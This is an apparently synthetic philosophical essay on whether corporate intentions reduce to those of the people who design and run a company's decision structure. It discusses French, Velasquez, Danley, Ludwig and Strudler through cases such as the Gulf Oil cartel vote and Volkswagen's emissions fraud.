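# Do Corporate Intentions Belong to the People Who Design and Run the Decision Structure?

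## French's account of corporate intention and the objection to it

Moral philosophers and business ethicists ask whether a company can intend what it does, in something like the way a person can, or whether talk of a company's intentions is shorthand for the intentions of the people who set it up and work in it. Such talk is common. Newspapers report that a manufacturer meant to drive out a rival, or that a bank never meant to mislead its customers. The law treats companies as persons for many purposes, so that they can own property, sign contracts and pay fines, but this does not settle the moral question, because a legislature can grant legal status to almost anything.

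Much of the modern debate goes back to the American philosopher Peter French, who published *The Corporation as a Moral Person* in 1979. French held that a company's procedures for reaching decisions give it intentions of its own, which can differ from what the people inside it intend. Hasnas (2012), in *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander the Great*, treats that paper as the start of three decades of argument that produced little agreement. In 1979 French also claimed that companies are "full-fledged moral persons", with the rights and duties persons usually have. The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Patricia Werhane objected that acting intentionally is not enough to make something a person. Donaldson pointed out that a cat about to attack a mouse acts intentionally. By 1995, after these objections, French had given up the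 claim that companies are moral persons, but he still held that they act on intentions of their own.

### Two conditions and a decision structure

Calling someone responsible can mean only that they did the thing, or it can mean that they have to answer for it. French was concerned with the second sense, and Hasnas reports his two conditions for it. The subject must have caused the event, and must either have intended the action or have intentionally done something from which the event directly followed. A company that never meant to poison a river could therefore meet the second condition if the poisoning followed directly from something it did mean to do, such as running a plant through the night.

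To pass, a company must have intentional acts that are not simply the acts of some identifiable person or group. French thought he could find them in how companies decide. He argued that every company has a corporate internal decision structure, or CID structure, with two parts. The organizational chart lays out the roles and their ranks, and the recognition rules let people inside the company tell that a decision is the company's and not just somebody's opinion. French called the chart the grammar of corporate decision-making and the rules its logic. A set of lecture slides on his paper, *Corporate Moral Agency*, compares the structure to chess. The chart corresponds to the list of pieces and the rules to the moves each piece may make, and the game is more than the movement of any one piece.

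There are two kinds of recognition rules. Procedural rules determine who has to vote and who has to ratify the vote. Policy rules concern the company's settled general aims, which French distinguished from its public image and looked for in sources such as its certificate of incorporation, its annual reports and the precedent of its past conduct.

French then uses an idea from Donald Davidson, a philosopher of action. One event can have several true descriptions, and it may be intentional under one but not another. In Davidson's example, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain. That man is Polonius, but Hamlet does not intentionally kill Polonius. French argued that a single event may likewise be both "executive X does this" and "corporation C does that", and that the CID structure "licenses" the move from the first description to the second. The rules of a meeting work in much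 the same way, since they make raising a hand count as voting only after the chair calls for votes. For French, the executive's act and the company's act are a single event, so whatever the executive's act causes, the company's act causes too.

On French's account, we can describe a decision as the company's if it came about by the proper procedure. We can say that the company made it for its own reasons, and hence intentionally, only if it also carries out company policy.

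### The Gulf Oil vote

French bases his illustration on Gulf Oil, which faced lawsuits in the 1970s over its part in an international uranium cartel. Time's *Energy* reported that the suits raised the question of whether Gulf had joined willingly or, as it protested, because the Canadian government forced it to. French invents three executives, X, Y and Z, who must decide whether Gulf will join. They have a large pile of factual reports, contingency plans, departmental positions, financial estimates and legal opinions from lower down the company. French says the review process has already diluted any private motives of the people who wrote them.

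X, Y and Z all vote yes. Gulf's CID structure has a rule that, roughly, when the holders of these three positions vote unanimously to do something that carries out general company policy or is consistent with it, the company has decided to do it for corporate reasons. So one may redescribe the vote as Gulf's decision to join the cartel. Since joining fits a policy of increasing profits, one may add that Gulf decided intentionally.

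French holds that even if X voted yes because he had taken a bribe, Gulf's reason would still be to reduce competition and so pay higher dividends to its shareholders. The same would hold if Y had a private motive that ran against company policy, or if Z had no reason at all, because Gulf's reason comes from its policy, while the executives' reasons explain their votes.

The example shows what the redescription permits, but it is less clear that the result is an intention. Michael Keeley, an early critic, accepted that a CID structure may help to identify behaviour as the organization's. He thought it "a large leap" from there to saying that the organization intended the effect. French's second kind of rule, the one about policy, is supposed to justify that step, but "consistent with policy" is a weak test. Staying out of the cartel for fear of antitrust fines would also have been consistent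 with a policy of increasing profits. If the policy fits both votes equally well, it can hardly explain why Gulf chose one of them. French needs the stronger reading, on which the decision carries out the policy. That reading requires an account of what makes this true of Gulf's decision when none of the three voters had the policy in mind.

The philosopher John Danley raised a different difficulty, about which rules count. According to slides on his reply, *Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry*, Danley argued that the official structure does not match how companies really decide, and that a description that did match would no longer serve as a standard for separating the company's acts from its employees' private ones. He also argued that if the charter defines what the company does, the company can never act illegally, since an unlawful act would fall outside the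 charter and so would not be the company's. French has some room to reply to the point about illegality, because he infers policy from past conduct as well as from founding documents. A firm with a record of chasing profit at the edge of the law may join an unlawful cartel in keeping with that record. But this reply makes the mismatch harder to deal with, because the more of a company's actual habits count as policy, the less the company can use policy to disown its employees' acts.

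### The objection in steps

An intention that one ascribes to an organization because its decision structure produced the decision is a structure-based intention. The objection to French is that every such intention is really the intention of the people who designed the structure or who operate it. That claim is the reduction, and the reasoning behind it goes like this:

1. People wrote the rules of the CID structure.
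2. People apply those rules, since a person takes each step that the structure calls for.
3. Nothing else in the structure (the chart, the policy manual, the minutes) has a mind.
4. Only something with a mind can intend anything.
5. So the intention behind a corporate act belongs to the people who wrote the rules or apply them.

Few people dispute that people wrote the rules, or that a policy manual has no mind. The fourth step usually goes unstated, though the argument depends heavily on it. Danley relied on something close to it when he accused French of equivocating. He argued that a company "intends" only in a stretched sense of the word, which would also apply to plants and chess computers. French partly conceded the point. In 1996 he wrote that "Corporations cannot, in any normal sense, desire and believe", and he moved to an account on which intending is a matter of planning.

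But the conclusion does not quite follow, even from all four premises. If only minds can intend, and only the people have minds, then nobody except the people can have intended that Gulf join the cartel in order to reduce competition, but it is possible that nobody did. A critic of French can therefore say either that the company's intention is really the people's or that there was no such intention, only a manner of speaking. Only the first position, the reduction, requires that some person had the intention.

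### Four claims about people and corporate acts

Part of the argument's appeal comes from four claims that are easy to run together:

- People cause the corporate act. Had nobody done anything, it would not have happened.
- People make up the corporate act. It consists of what they do and of nothing else.
- People's intentions fully explain the corporate act.
- People alone are responsible for the corporate act.

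A variant of the Gulf case pulls them apart. Suppose that X and Y vote yes and Z votes no, and that an old bylaw lets two votes out of three carry a motion. Suppose also that a junior lawyer had warned that the cartel was probably illegal, and that the warning dropped out as departments summarized one another's summaries, with each employee reasonably leaving the point to someone else. Gulf joins. People caused that, on any view. (French would put it his own way, since for him the votes and the decision are one event.)

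Whether people also make up the act is harder to say. Three people raising their hands in a restaurant don't commit a company to anything, so the votes amount to a decision by Gulf only together with the bylaw. Werhane calls corporate acts secondary actions, which one ascribes to a company because of what people did on its behalf. French pointed to predicates that fit only groups, such as "disbanded" and "passed an amendment", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes. But a predicate can fit only groups even when the group is nothing but people, as when a crowd surrounds a building. A critic can add that a bylaw is just what some people once did and others go on accepting. The same encyclopedia entry quotes the philosopher David Sosa, who considers a group's mind "some sort of construct from those minds" that its members have. So the claim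 that people make up the act may survive the Gulf case. It is harder to defend when a company's software renews a supply contract every January under a standing instruction. People caused the renewal when they set up the instruction, but no human act is part of the renewal itself.

The claim about explanation fails more plainly. If X, Y and Z kept the same beliefs and motives, but the unanimity rule from French's example replaced the old bylaw, Gulf would stay out. Their beliefs and motives therefore cannot fully explain what Gulf does. Including whoever wrote the bylaw helps a little, but that person meant to prevent deadlock and had probably never thought about uranium. The rule made a difference to Gulf's decision that nobody had intended.

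Each person in the variant may have an excuse. The executives never saw the warning, and the employees had fair grounds to think that someone else would pass it on. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that such cases leave a shortfall of responsibility, and that we have reason to make it up by holding the company responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the idea of a shortfall because, they argue, a bad outcome does not bring with it a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear. On either view, it is false that the people alone are responsible in this case, because for Pettit the company is responsible and for Bhargava and Velasquez perhaps nobody is. Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that a company could have all the capacities that defenders of corporate responsibility describe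 and still not be to blame for a particular act. If they are right, showing that Gulf had an intention of its own would not be enough to show that it was at fault.

### Designers and operators

One might still want to blame whoever arranged the reporting so that warnings could be lost before reaching the top. That person is a designer, someone who sets up or changes a decision structure. X, Y, Z and the employees who wrote the summaries are operators, people who fill roles in the structure and take its steps. Danley used both terms in his reply to French, where he compared the corporation to a machine and said that our concern should be with its "operators and designers". One person can be both, as when a director follows the voting rules to amend the bylaws.

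The objection groups together the people who wrote the rules and those who apply them, which is a problem because designers and operators know different things at different times. Suppose that in the original Gulf vote Y and Z, like X, had only private reasons. The operators knew about the cartel and meant Gulf to join it, but not for the sake of dividends. The designers wanted dividends but had never heard of the cartel. No single person, then, had Gulf's supposed intention of joining the cartel for the sake of dividends. A defender of the reduction can credit the operators with the decision and the designers with the reason, but must then explain how a decision and a reason held by different people form an intention that belongs to anyone.

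Sometimes the designer does have the whole corporate intention. Pettit worries about people who incorporate so that they can do harm without any of them being held fully responsible, and Bhargava and Velasquez answer that such people are responsible for creating an organization with that aim. This answer is convincing for founders who intended the harm from the start, but it does not apply to someone who wrote an ordinary bylaw.

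Bhargava and Velasquez argue that AI systems differ from companies because companies consist of agents and act through them, while AI systems do neither. That contrast is less secure for an agent pipeline, which is software in which several AI model instances with assigned roles pass work to one another and act through tools. Like a company, a pipeline has a chart of roles and rules about whose output counts. But software takes the steps that human operators take in a company, so the objection rests much more heavily on the designers.

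## Velasquez: corporate acts begin in the people who carry them out

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist at Santa Clara University, argues that responsibility for a corporate act lies with the people who carry it out. He first made the case in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). As Goto points out in *Corporate Moral Agency*, a Japanese-language comparison of French and Velasquez, Velasquez accepted that a company's act involves more than what its members do. It also involves the relations between their positions, and rules in the wider society under which their behaviour counts as the company's. But he rejected French's inference from this that the company itself is to blame.

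### The origination condition

Velasquez takes his picture of responsibility from the criminal law, which looks for a guilty mind and a guilty act. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility for an act belongs to the agent, or agents, in whom the act originates.
2. An act originates in an agent only if that agent formed the intention or plan to bring it about, and also brought it about intentionally by moving a body under that agent's direct control.
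3. A corporation, considered apart from its members, has no mind in which to form an intention and no body that it directly controls.
4. So a corporate act does not originate in the corporation.
5. It originates in the members who intentionally bring it about by moving their own bodies, and they are morally responsible for it.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Velasquez uses "direct control" to mean the control I have over my own arm but not over a colleague's. Other people may help me form my plan, but the plan and the movement must both be mine. He calls this combination mind/body unity and says that corporations lack it.

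French would answer that a company's policies supply the intention. According to Goto, Velasquez allowed that we can infer an intention from a company's policies and ascribe it to the company. But Velasquez denied that this makes the company's act intentional, because a policy neither forms nor carries out an intention. People produced the policy through their own intentional acts, and it takes effect only when other people freely choose to follow it.

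The rest of the argument doesn't give the last step enough support. An act that does not originate in the company originates in its members only if some member meets both parts of the condition. This is easy to show when a sales director decides to lie to a customer and then does so, but much harder when no member planned the company's act.

In a separate argument, Velasquez says that to call something morally responsible for a wrong is to say that it is liable to blame and punishment. But nobody can punish a company without punishing its members, some of whom may be innocent. Holding the company responsible therefore amounts to saying that we may punish one person for what another entity did. He called the view that permits this a "dangerous organicism". He had in mind theories that treat the state as a living whole that may sacrifice the interests of its parts, the citizens. He feared that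 people would come to think of companies and their employees in the same way.

This second argument is the weaker of the two. A prison sentence often hurts the prisoner's children, but we still hold the prisoner responsible. Bearing a loss also differs from being guilty, a distinction Garrett draws in *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility* (1989). He imagines a disaster to which both current and former managers of a firm contributed. A penalty taken from the salaries and shares of those who stayed makes them pay for more than they did. Garrett thinks this can be fair, because people who join an association accept the risk of taking on its outstanding moral debts, especially if they profit from it. He adds that the managers who left remain partly responsible. So a fine can fall on innocent people without implying that they did anything wrong, which makes the objection to corporate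 punishment much weaker.

### When one person plans and another acts

Companies often have one person plan an act and another carry it out, so it matters what the origination condition implies in such cases. Suppose a plant manager decides to dump waste solvent in a river and tells a worker to do it after dark. The worker knows what is in the drums and empties them into the river. The act originates in him, because he moved his own arms and formed his own plan, though with help, which Velasquez allows.

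The manager is the harder case because he planned the dumping but physically did nothing except give an order. Whether he originated the dumping as well as the order depends on whether an agent can bring things about through what other people freely choose to do. If an agent can bring about only what he does with his own body, the manager originated only the order.

Velasquez's later work favours the narrower reading. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine someone who begs a hot-tempered friend to punch a rude barista, and the friend does it. They hold that the person who begged may be responsible for pressuring or manipulating his friend, but that begging does not make him responsible for the punch. He would be responsible for it only if he could make the friend throw it, for instance by coercion, drugs or hypnotism.

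The narrow reading has a problem when the person who moves is innocent. Suppose the manager has relabelled the drums and the worker believes he is emptying out rainwater. The manager intends to pollute the river but never touches the drums, and the worker empties them without intending to pollute. Since no one has both formed the plan and carried it out with his own body, the narrow reading implies that the pollution originates in nobody, which can't be right. Velasquez would presumably say that tricking the worker is a way of making him do it, much like hypnotism. But he would then be allowing that a person can sometimes act through someone else's body.

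The remaining difference is that the manager deceives one worker, while the other goes along willingly. The willing worker chooses freely, so we can blame that worker as well as the manager. It is less clear why the worker's choice should excuse the manager. Someone who pays an arsonist to burn down a rival's shop seems blameworthy for the fire, not just for the payment, even though the arsonist could have refused.

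On either reading of the part about bodies, designers are usually not responsible for the corporate act, because they don't meet the other half of the condition, which requires a plan to do that act. Suppose a finance director writes a rule that every branch must cut its overtime bill by a tenth each year, and three years later a supervisor falsifies timesheets to meet the target. The director did not plan for anyone to falsify anything, so the falsification does not originate in her. She may still be responsible for the rule, and that might be a serious matter if she could see that it would push people to cheat. Bhargava and Velasquez treat responsibility for starting a company, or for designing it in a certain way, as a different question from responsibility for a particular corporate act.

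Under the reduction, structure-based intentions belong to designers or operators. Velasquez's argument, at least in its 1983 form, applies mainly to the operators. That suits a company in which a person takes every step, but it gives little guidance about a step that no person takes.

### Acting without moving one's own body

Himmelreich (2018), in *Agency and Embodiment*, cites Velasquez's paper as the classic statement of the view that a group cannot be an agent because it has no body. He breaks the requirement of a body into three assumptions: an agent must perform the act herself, performing it requires her body to move, and her body means her biological body. The best reply to this requirement is probably that people act through others all the time.

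Himmelreich tests the three assumptions with a pair of cases. Twin Jim wants to break the window of an old garden shed, so he throws a stone at it. Jim wants the same thing, but his body stays still while he controls a ball-firing machine with his thoughts through a brain–machine interface. Himmelreich assumes that every action has an agent and that agents must have mental states. Breaking the window was an action when Twin Jim did it, and using a different tool should not change that. The machine has no mental states, so the agent must be Jim, and at least one of the three assumptions is false.

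Himmelreich argues that preparing to break the window and breaking it are two different actions, because Jim could have loaded and aimed the machine and then decided not to fire. This answers the possible objection that Jim acted earlier, when he set up the machine, and that the broken window was only a consequence.

This is a convincing argument against requiring flesh and blood, but it does little to show that a company can act. Jim controls the machine about as directly as he controls his arm, so Velasquez could count the machine as part of Jim's body and keep his condition more or less intact. A company doesn't control its employees that directly, because they can refuse. To allow for acts by groups, Himmelreich has to give up the assumption that an agent must perform her acts herself. That makes possible what he calls proxy action, in which one party is the agent and another performs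 the act.

Lawyers are a better example of this than Jim. A client may settle a lawsuit when her lawyer signs the papers, even if she is asleep. If that counts as her settling, then needing other people to do things for it is no reason to say that a company cannot act.

But the client has a mind, and we treat the signature as hers because, before going to bed, she had decided to settle. Himmelreich himself says that rejecting the demand for a body does not remove the demand for a mind. Velasquez can therefore concede much about bodies and still hold that no company ever formed a plan for its employees to carry out. Twenty years after his first paper, he concentrated on defending that claim.

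### As-if intentions

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez argues that individual members are always causally responsible for any act of a corporation. He also argues that whenever we ascribe an intention to a corporation, it is an as-if intention, one that the corporation does not literally have.

The thesis about causes allows that an organization can do things that none of its members can do, such as merge with another organization. But Velasquez says that particular members always bring about such acts. They act on their own desires and beliefs, and no "ghostly organizational spirit" works through them.

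French could accept nearly all of that, since he never thought that companies act without people. The word "members" causes more difficulty. When a company's software renews the supply contract every January, the people who caused this year's renewal are those who set up the standing instruction, and they may have left long ago. Velasquez could count former members, as Garrett does when he assigns responsibility, but Velasquez's thesis would then trace the renewal to designers, who may have given no thought to this year's contract.

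Velasquez also accuses his opponents of a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Defenders of corporate responsibility often point to things that are true of a company but of none of its members, such as its ability to survive the replacement of everyone in it. They conclude that the company must be a real individual, distinct from the people. This commits the fallacy because it assumes that if a company were nothing more than its members, it could have no properties that they lack. A heap of sand may be too heavy to lift although every grain is light, yet the heap is nothing more than the sand. Goto reports that Velasquez classes companies with crowds and heaps, in contrast to real individuals such as horses, frogs and bacteria. In Velasquez's view, we may say that a group intends something that none of its members intends, but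 this does not show that the group has a real intention.

The charge is fair against anyone who argues from a company's long life or from the verbs we apply to it. It is weaker against French, who had a further reason for talking of corporate intentions. A heap's weight is just the sum of its grains' weights, but a company's decision depends on its voting rule as well as its members' votes. French thought that the company's rules and policies explained why the decision counted as intentional.

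Velasquez's answer to that rests on a view about minds. He holds that an intention is a mental state, directed at something, of a kind that only a conscious mind can have. A company with intentions of its own would therefore need a single consciousness in which they came together. It has many conscious members but no consciousness besides theirs, so its intentions can only be as-if intentions. There are two ways of ascribing these:

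- A descriptive ascription reports a pattern of behaviour that looks enough like intentional behaviour to make the description useful. A toy robot keeps walking although there is an obstacle ahead, and someone says that it thinks the way is clear.
- A prescriptive ascription lays down how people are to treat something. A child playing with toy soldiers says that his soldier thinks he is the enemy of his friend's soldier. Looking more closely at the soldier would not show whether this was true, because the child made it so, for the purposes of the game, by declaring it.

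Velasquez compares prescriptive ascriptions to what the philosopher John Searle calls institutional facts, which hold because people collectively accept them. For example, certain shells are money where people agree to treat them as money. Velasquez thinks corporate beliefs and aims are of this kind. When a chief executive authorizes a committee to write a statement of the company's beliefs, the company has those beliefs because the committee had permission to say so. People are also prescribing when they assign a company responsibility for something its members did through a decision structure. In Velasquez's view, French mistook the prescription for a description and looked for features of the company that would make it true.

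This account is harder to reconcile with the reduction than one might expect. Even if every member of the committee privately thinks the statement is nonsense, the company still has the beliefs set out in it, in the only sense in which Velasquez thinks a company can have beliefs, though nobody on the committee holds them. Velasquez therefore doesn't need to find a person behind each corporate intention, such as someone who wanted Gulf to join the cartel for the sake of dividends. He can say that the company's intention is a useful fiction, and that the real intentions of the people who acted may have been quite different.

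One difficulty for Velasquez's view is that corporate plans seem to have more effect than toy soldiers' opinions do. When a board resolves to open in Spain, its resolution leads people to rent offices and hire staff, and a competitor who knows about it can predict much of this. Velasquez would reply that the members do all this because they have read the resolution and choose to act on it. Goto objects that Velasquez never explains how members' separate desires and beliefs combine into a corporate act, or how a company's aims come to influence what its members want. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say why the act should begin with the employee who signs the lease in Madrid and not earlier.

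French later held that to intend is to plan, hoping to avoid the problem about corporate desires and beliefs. The business ethicist Denis Arnold took up this view in 2006. He conceded that corporate desires may be metaphors but argued that corporate plans are real. On his account, they are shared intentions in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, which means that each person intends the joint activity, their more detailed plans fit together, and they all know this. David Rönnegard, another critic of corporate responsibility, replied that on these conditions a company would have an intention only if every member shared it. Even if Arnold can relax that requirement, shared intentions exist in the minds of the people who share them. He may have shown that corporate intentions are real, but someone who reduces them to the intentions of individuals could gladly accept his account.

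### The excuse argument

In 2019 Bhargava and Velasquez took a different approach, arguing that even if companies have intentions, they are almost never to blame.

Bhargava and Velasquez begin with wrongs for which some of a company's members are themselves morally responsible. If the company intended such a wrong, it did so because those members gave it that intention. It could act only through them and had no meaningful way to reject what they put into it. Bhargava and Velasquez compare this to a familiar thought experiment in which an evil neuroscientist alters a woman's brain so that she can only commit the crime he has chosen. We would excuse her, and they think we should excuse the company for the same reason. At most, it ought to feel the sort of regret a careful driver feels after hitting a child who ran into the road. They do not extend the excuse to AI agents, which they say have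 no members to act through, although somebody gave those agents their aims too.

When no member is morally responsible for a wrong, a defender of corporate responsibility might say that the company is to blame because it had the bad intention and its members caused the harm. Bhargava and Velasquez answer with a story about a Mafia boss who plans to kill a man called Sollozo at a wedding. Before he can, the toddler in his arms picks up a gun, thinking it is a toy, and shoots Sollozo dead. The boss wanted this death, but he did not murder anyone, because his intention played no part in the shooting. For a company to be to blame, its intention would likewise have to cause its members' actions in the right way.

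Companies give orders and pay people to follow them, which might seem to explain how a company's decision leads its members to act. Bhargava and Velasquez object that the members who give the orders are the same people whose attitudes make up the decision, and that it makes no sense to speak of ordering someone who is also giving the order. That may be true of a partnership whose three members vote and then carry out the result themselves, but it is not true of a delivery driver who follows a route set by a head office he has never visited.

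The neuroscientist comparison also has a problem. His victim had her own mind and values before the operation, and he overrode them. A company has no earlier will for its members to override, since whatever attitudes it has came from them. My own decisions depend entirely on my brain, and I can't reject its input either, but that is how I control what I do and hardly an excuse for it. Bhargava and Velasquez could respond that employees, unlike brain cells, have plans. This difference matters when a few people hijack a company for their own purposes. Bhargava and Velasquez give the example of a foreign official who plants a mole in the oil company BP to cause a spill, and it does seem wrong to blame BP for that. But the natural explanation is that the mole got round BP's procedures, and it would be odd to offer the same excuse for a decision that passed every company review.

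Philip Pettit's account of corporate control helps to explain why. He argues that a group can control what happens by maintaining a constitution that assigns a task to some members and has others ready to ensure it gets done if they fail. An insurer's rules, for example, might require its assessors to reject a certain kind of claim. If one assessor refuses to sign the letter, or is on holiday, the claim goes to the next. The person who signs varies from week to week, but the letter goes out regardless. No assessor has the control over the insurer that the neuroscientist has over his victim, because each assessor could have declined without changing the outcome.

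Velasquez can rightly say that people keep these rules going too, and that the letters would stop if all of them stopped, but this doesn't give any one of them control over the outcome. His origination condition requires an agent who both forms the plan and carries it out. An assessor who knowingly signs a letter may meet that condition for her own letter, yet she has little say over whether the claimant gets paid. The people who can change the rules have the most say, and they may never see the claim.

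## Designers, owners or leaders as the real intenders

Velasquez traced a corporate act to the people who plan it and carry it out with their own bodies. Other critics of French also attribute the company's supposed intention to people, but they disagree about which people. Danley names those who design and operate the company, the philosopher of action Kirk Ludwig names its shareholders, and the business ethicist Alan Strudler names its leaders.

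### Danley's machine

Danley's advice to look to a company's operators and designers rests on his comparison of the company to a machine in his 1980 reply to French. Slides on his paper, *Corporate Moral Agency*, quote him as writing that a corporation is "more like a machine than an organism". People invent, design, modify and operate it. Danley added that corporations, like many machines, are "controlled by the few for the benefit of the few".

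Whether a corporation is more like a machine or an organism matters because an organism can have aims that nobody gave it. A dog may bite a visitor for its own reasons, whatever its owner wanted. If a printing press crushes someone's hand, we ask whether someone built it badly, removed a guard or ran it carelessly, not what the press's reasons were.

French could answer that a company, unlike a press, makes decisions. But some machines do too, such as the chess computer Danley mentioned when he accused French of equivocating. French claimed to be using "intend" in the ordinary sense, and Danley meant the example to show that French wasn't.

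A chess program has a procedure for choosing moves and something like a policy, since it scores positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. These correspond to French's two kinds of rule. Suppose the program sacrifices a knight, and the sacrifice wins the game six moves later. The program chose the move by its procedure, and the move carried out its policy. If that is enough for intention, the computer intended to sacrifice the knight in order to win, in the same sense in which Gulf intended to join the cartel. But we mean more than this when we say that a human player intended the sacrifice.

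Someone might accept the conclusion that chess computers have intentions. Danley resists it because of how intentions bear on responsibility. We look at people's intentions to decide whether they acted with malice or premeditation, and we expect remorse if they did. Nobody thinks a chess program malicious for setting a trap. Danley quoted an English jurist's quip that corporations have "no pants to kick, no soul to damn", and he feared that French's view would allow crimes without criminals. These concerns about responsibility are a good reason to think that whatever the chess computer has is not enough for blame, but a weaker reason to deny that it intends anything. French himself later separated the two questions when he gave up corporate personhood but kept corporate intentions.

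The chess example also raises a problem for Danley's own advice to look to the designers and operators for the intention. The programmer wanted the program to win but may be too weak a player to see the point of giving up the knight, and the person who started the program may not even know how a knight moves. In that case, neither of them intended the sacrifice. The example fits the view that the machine's intention is only a manner of speaking, but it is hard to reconcile with reducing that intention to the intentions of designers and operators.

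Danley's remark about "the few" also conflates owners and managers, who are separate groups in a large company. The owner of a small print shop controls the press and takes the profit, but in a publicly traded company, managers have most of the control and shareholders are supposed to get most of the benefit. Ludwig bases his account on the shareholders, and Strudler bases his on the managers.

### Shareholders and their proxies

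Ludwig wants to explain how it can be true that a bank lent someone money if the bank has no mind. He calls his account, in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), deflationary, which means that on his view our talk about what companies do commits us to less than it seems to. It builds up from simple cases:

1. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, there is one event with two agents. "They carried the sofa" is true because of what each of them did, and there is no third agent, the pair, that did any carrying.
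2. Organizations add roles, which depend on collective acceptance just as money does. Ludwig calls a role such as treasurer a status role. The treasurer fulfils her function partly by acting intentionally as treasurer, whereas a banknote doesn't have to do anything.
3. Shareholders occupy one of the roles in a corporation, and Ludwig identifies the corporation with them.
4. Managers and employees occupy other roles, which make them proxy agents of the shareholders. A proxy agent is a person whose act counts, by agreement, as the act of another person or group. When a loan officer signs a contract, the shareholders have lent the money, much as a group has announced something once its spokesperson has read out the statement.

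The last step extends to groups the case of the client whose lawyer settles her lawsuit while she sleeps.

An obvious objection is that a bank can outlive all its shareholders. Ludwig answers that people belong to a corporation at particular times, so when we say that a bank opened in 1920 and financed a railway in 1950, we are talking about whoever held its shares in each of those years. In the same way, we can say that the American president has lived in the White House since 1800 without meaning that one person has held the office all that time.

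This seems a good answer to the argument from turnover, but it supports a fairly modest conclusion. According to Strudler, Ludwig's earlier paper, from 2007, argues that there is no theoretical reason to postulate an entity beyond a corporation's individual members. Ludwig offers a way to understand what we say about companies without supposing that they have minds, but he does not claim to have proved that no organization could ever have one.

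His account also explains corporate acts better than it explains corporate intentions. Unlike the sleeping client, most shareholders have decided nothing about the particular loans or other deals that others make for them. They may intend, in a general way, that the managers run the business, but that is very different from intending to finance a railway.

It is also unclear whether the shareholders are the right group. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* (2017), contrasts corporations with clubs. He thinks that a club's membership does whatever the club does, but that no class of a corporation's members stands in the same relation to it. Shareholders used to look like the best candidates. On the traditional picture, the owners of a firm that has grown too large for them to manage hire agents to work on their behalf, which is close to what Ludwig describes. *Mass Corporate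 Governance* (2026), a law review article, argues that this picture is going out of date because intermediaries increasingly stand between investors and companies, and the right to a share's financial returns is now routinely separated from the right to vote it.

A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in a bank bears some of the gains and losses, but a fund manager she has never heard of casts the votes. If the fund is the shareholder, Ludwig has to apply his analysis to the fund as well, which he can do because each layer eventually leads to people. He can also say that the nurse need only accept the general arrangement, just as people who use banknotes accept a currency without following monetary policy. But the more general her acceptance is, the less we can infer from it about what she intends the bank to do.

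### Leaders and the people they enlist

In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) grants French more than Danley or Velasquez would. He accepts for the sake of argument that some groups have intentions, even ones that don't simply match their members' intentions. He then asks which people make up the group that did wrong. His main case is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which engineers directed by management developed devices that switched on during official tests and hid how much the company's diesel cars polluted.

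Strudler argues that if the group responsible for the fraud is just Volkswagen's management, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming the management. Corporate responsibility is worth talking about only if the corporation includes more people, and most who defend the idea do include ordinary employees. But something then has to connect those employees' wills with the plan to commit fraud. Most of them installed windshields, cleaned floors or served lunch, and the people behind the plan hid it from them.

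Strudler compares them to the crew of a captured ship, enslaved by three pirates. The pirates agree to sail south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew are scrubbing the deck. It would be strange to say that everyone on board turned the ship. The crew took no part in the decision and authorized nobody to make it, and their scrubbing did nothing to turn the ship.

Defenders of corporate agency have suggested several ties between employees and the company's decisions, and Strudler rejects each of them:

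- Pettit suggests that employees commit themselves to standing behind what the company's spokespeople say. Strudler answers that an electrician at Volkswagen agrees to take orders about wiring and has no reason to promise anything more. An employee of an arms firm may protest against its weapons in public and stay only because she needs the money.
- French relies on the organizational chart together with the fact of employment. Strudler imagines drawing up a chart that lists himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that lets him commit crimes. If he then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the three of them have not done it as a group. Employment doesn't supply the missing authority either. Strudler's example is Gustav, a tree trimmer whom Volkswagen dismisses and then hires back as a contractor to do the same work under the same direction. It seems arbitrary to call his trimming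 a corporate act before the change but not after it.
- Bratman distinguishes a kernel of people who set the organization's rules and favour following them from a penumbra of people who go along for reasons that the kernel gives them, such as a wage. But Gustav the contractor also acts for reasons that the kernel gives him.

Strudler concludes that the responsible agents in business are leaders and the people whose cooperation they enlist, singly or in groups. At Volkswagen these were some managers and engineers. A large firm may contain several such groups, perhaps one in accounting and another in research. Strudler has changed his mind since 2000, when he and William Laufer argued that some people hold a high enough position for their actions and intentions to be the organization's own.

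A person may belong to the group that made a decision without taking part in it. A parliament can pass a law while a third of its members are absent, and those members still belong to the parliament that passed it. Strudler could reply that they could have voted, while a worker who fits car seats usually has no say. That seems right, but it makes his conclusion depend on how a company is run. He acknowledges that German law is meant to give Volkswagen's workers a voice in governing the firm, but he doubts that it gives them much real control and leaves the matter open. His argument might not exclude anyone in a cooperative whose workers all debate and vote on its plans.

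Strudler's position also does not fully reduce corporate intentions to those of individuals. He allows that the three pirates may form an agent whose attitudes differ from their own. The executives X, Y and Z might then form one too, and it might intend to join the cartel for the sake of dividends even though none of the three had that intention. In that case, Strudler would have reassigned Gulf's intention from the company to a committee without showing that it belonged to any individual.

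Strudler and Ludwig disagree most clearly about shareholders. Like Garrett, Strudler thinks it can be fair to make comparatively innocent people pay for a company's wrongs, and he means the shareholders. But on his account, owning the company does not by itself give them a part in the wrong.

### A bank with old rules

Suppose a small team at a bank wrote the bank's rules for approving business loans twelve years ago. One rule rejects any firm that has been at its current address for less than three years, because the team had found that firms that moved often were more likely to default. Everyone on the team has since left. Clerks check each application against the rules and cannot make exceptions. Funds hold most of the bank's shares on behalf of savers, and the directors have never discussed the address rule.

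Last year a flood forced nearly all the shops in one district to move. The bank now refuses loans to almost every shopkeeper there, including a baker whose business is sound. On French's account, the refusals follow the bank's procedures and carry out its policy of limiting defaults, so the bank refuses the baker intentionally, in order to limit defaults.

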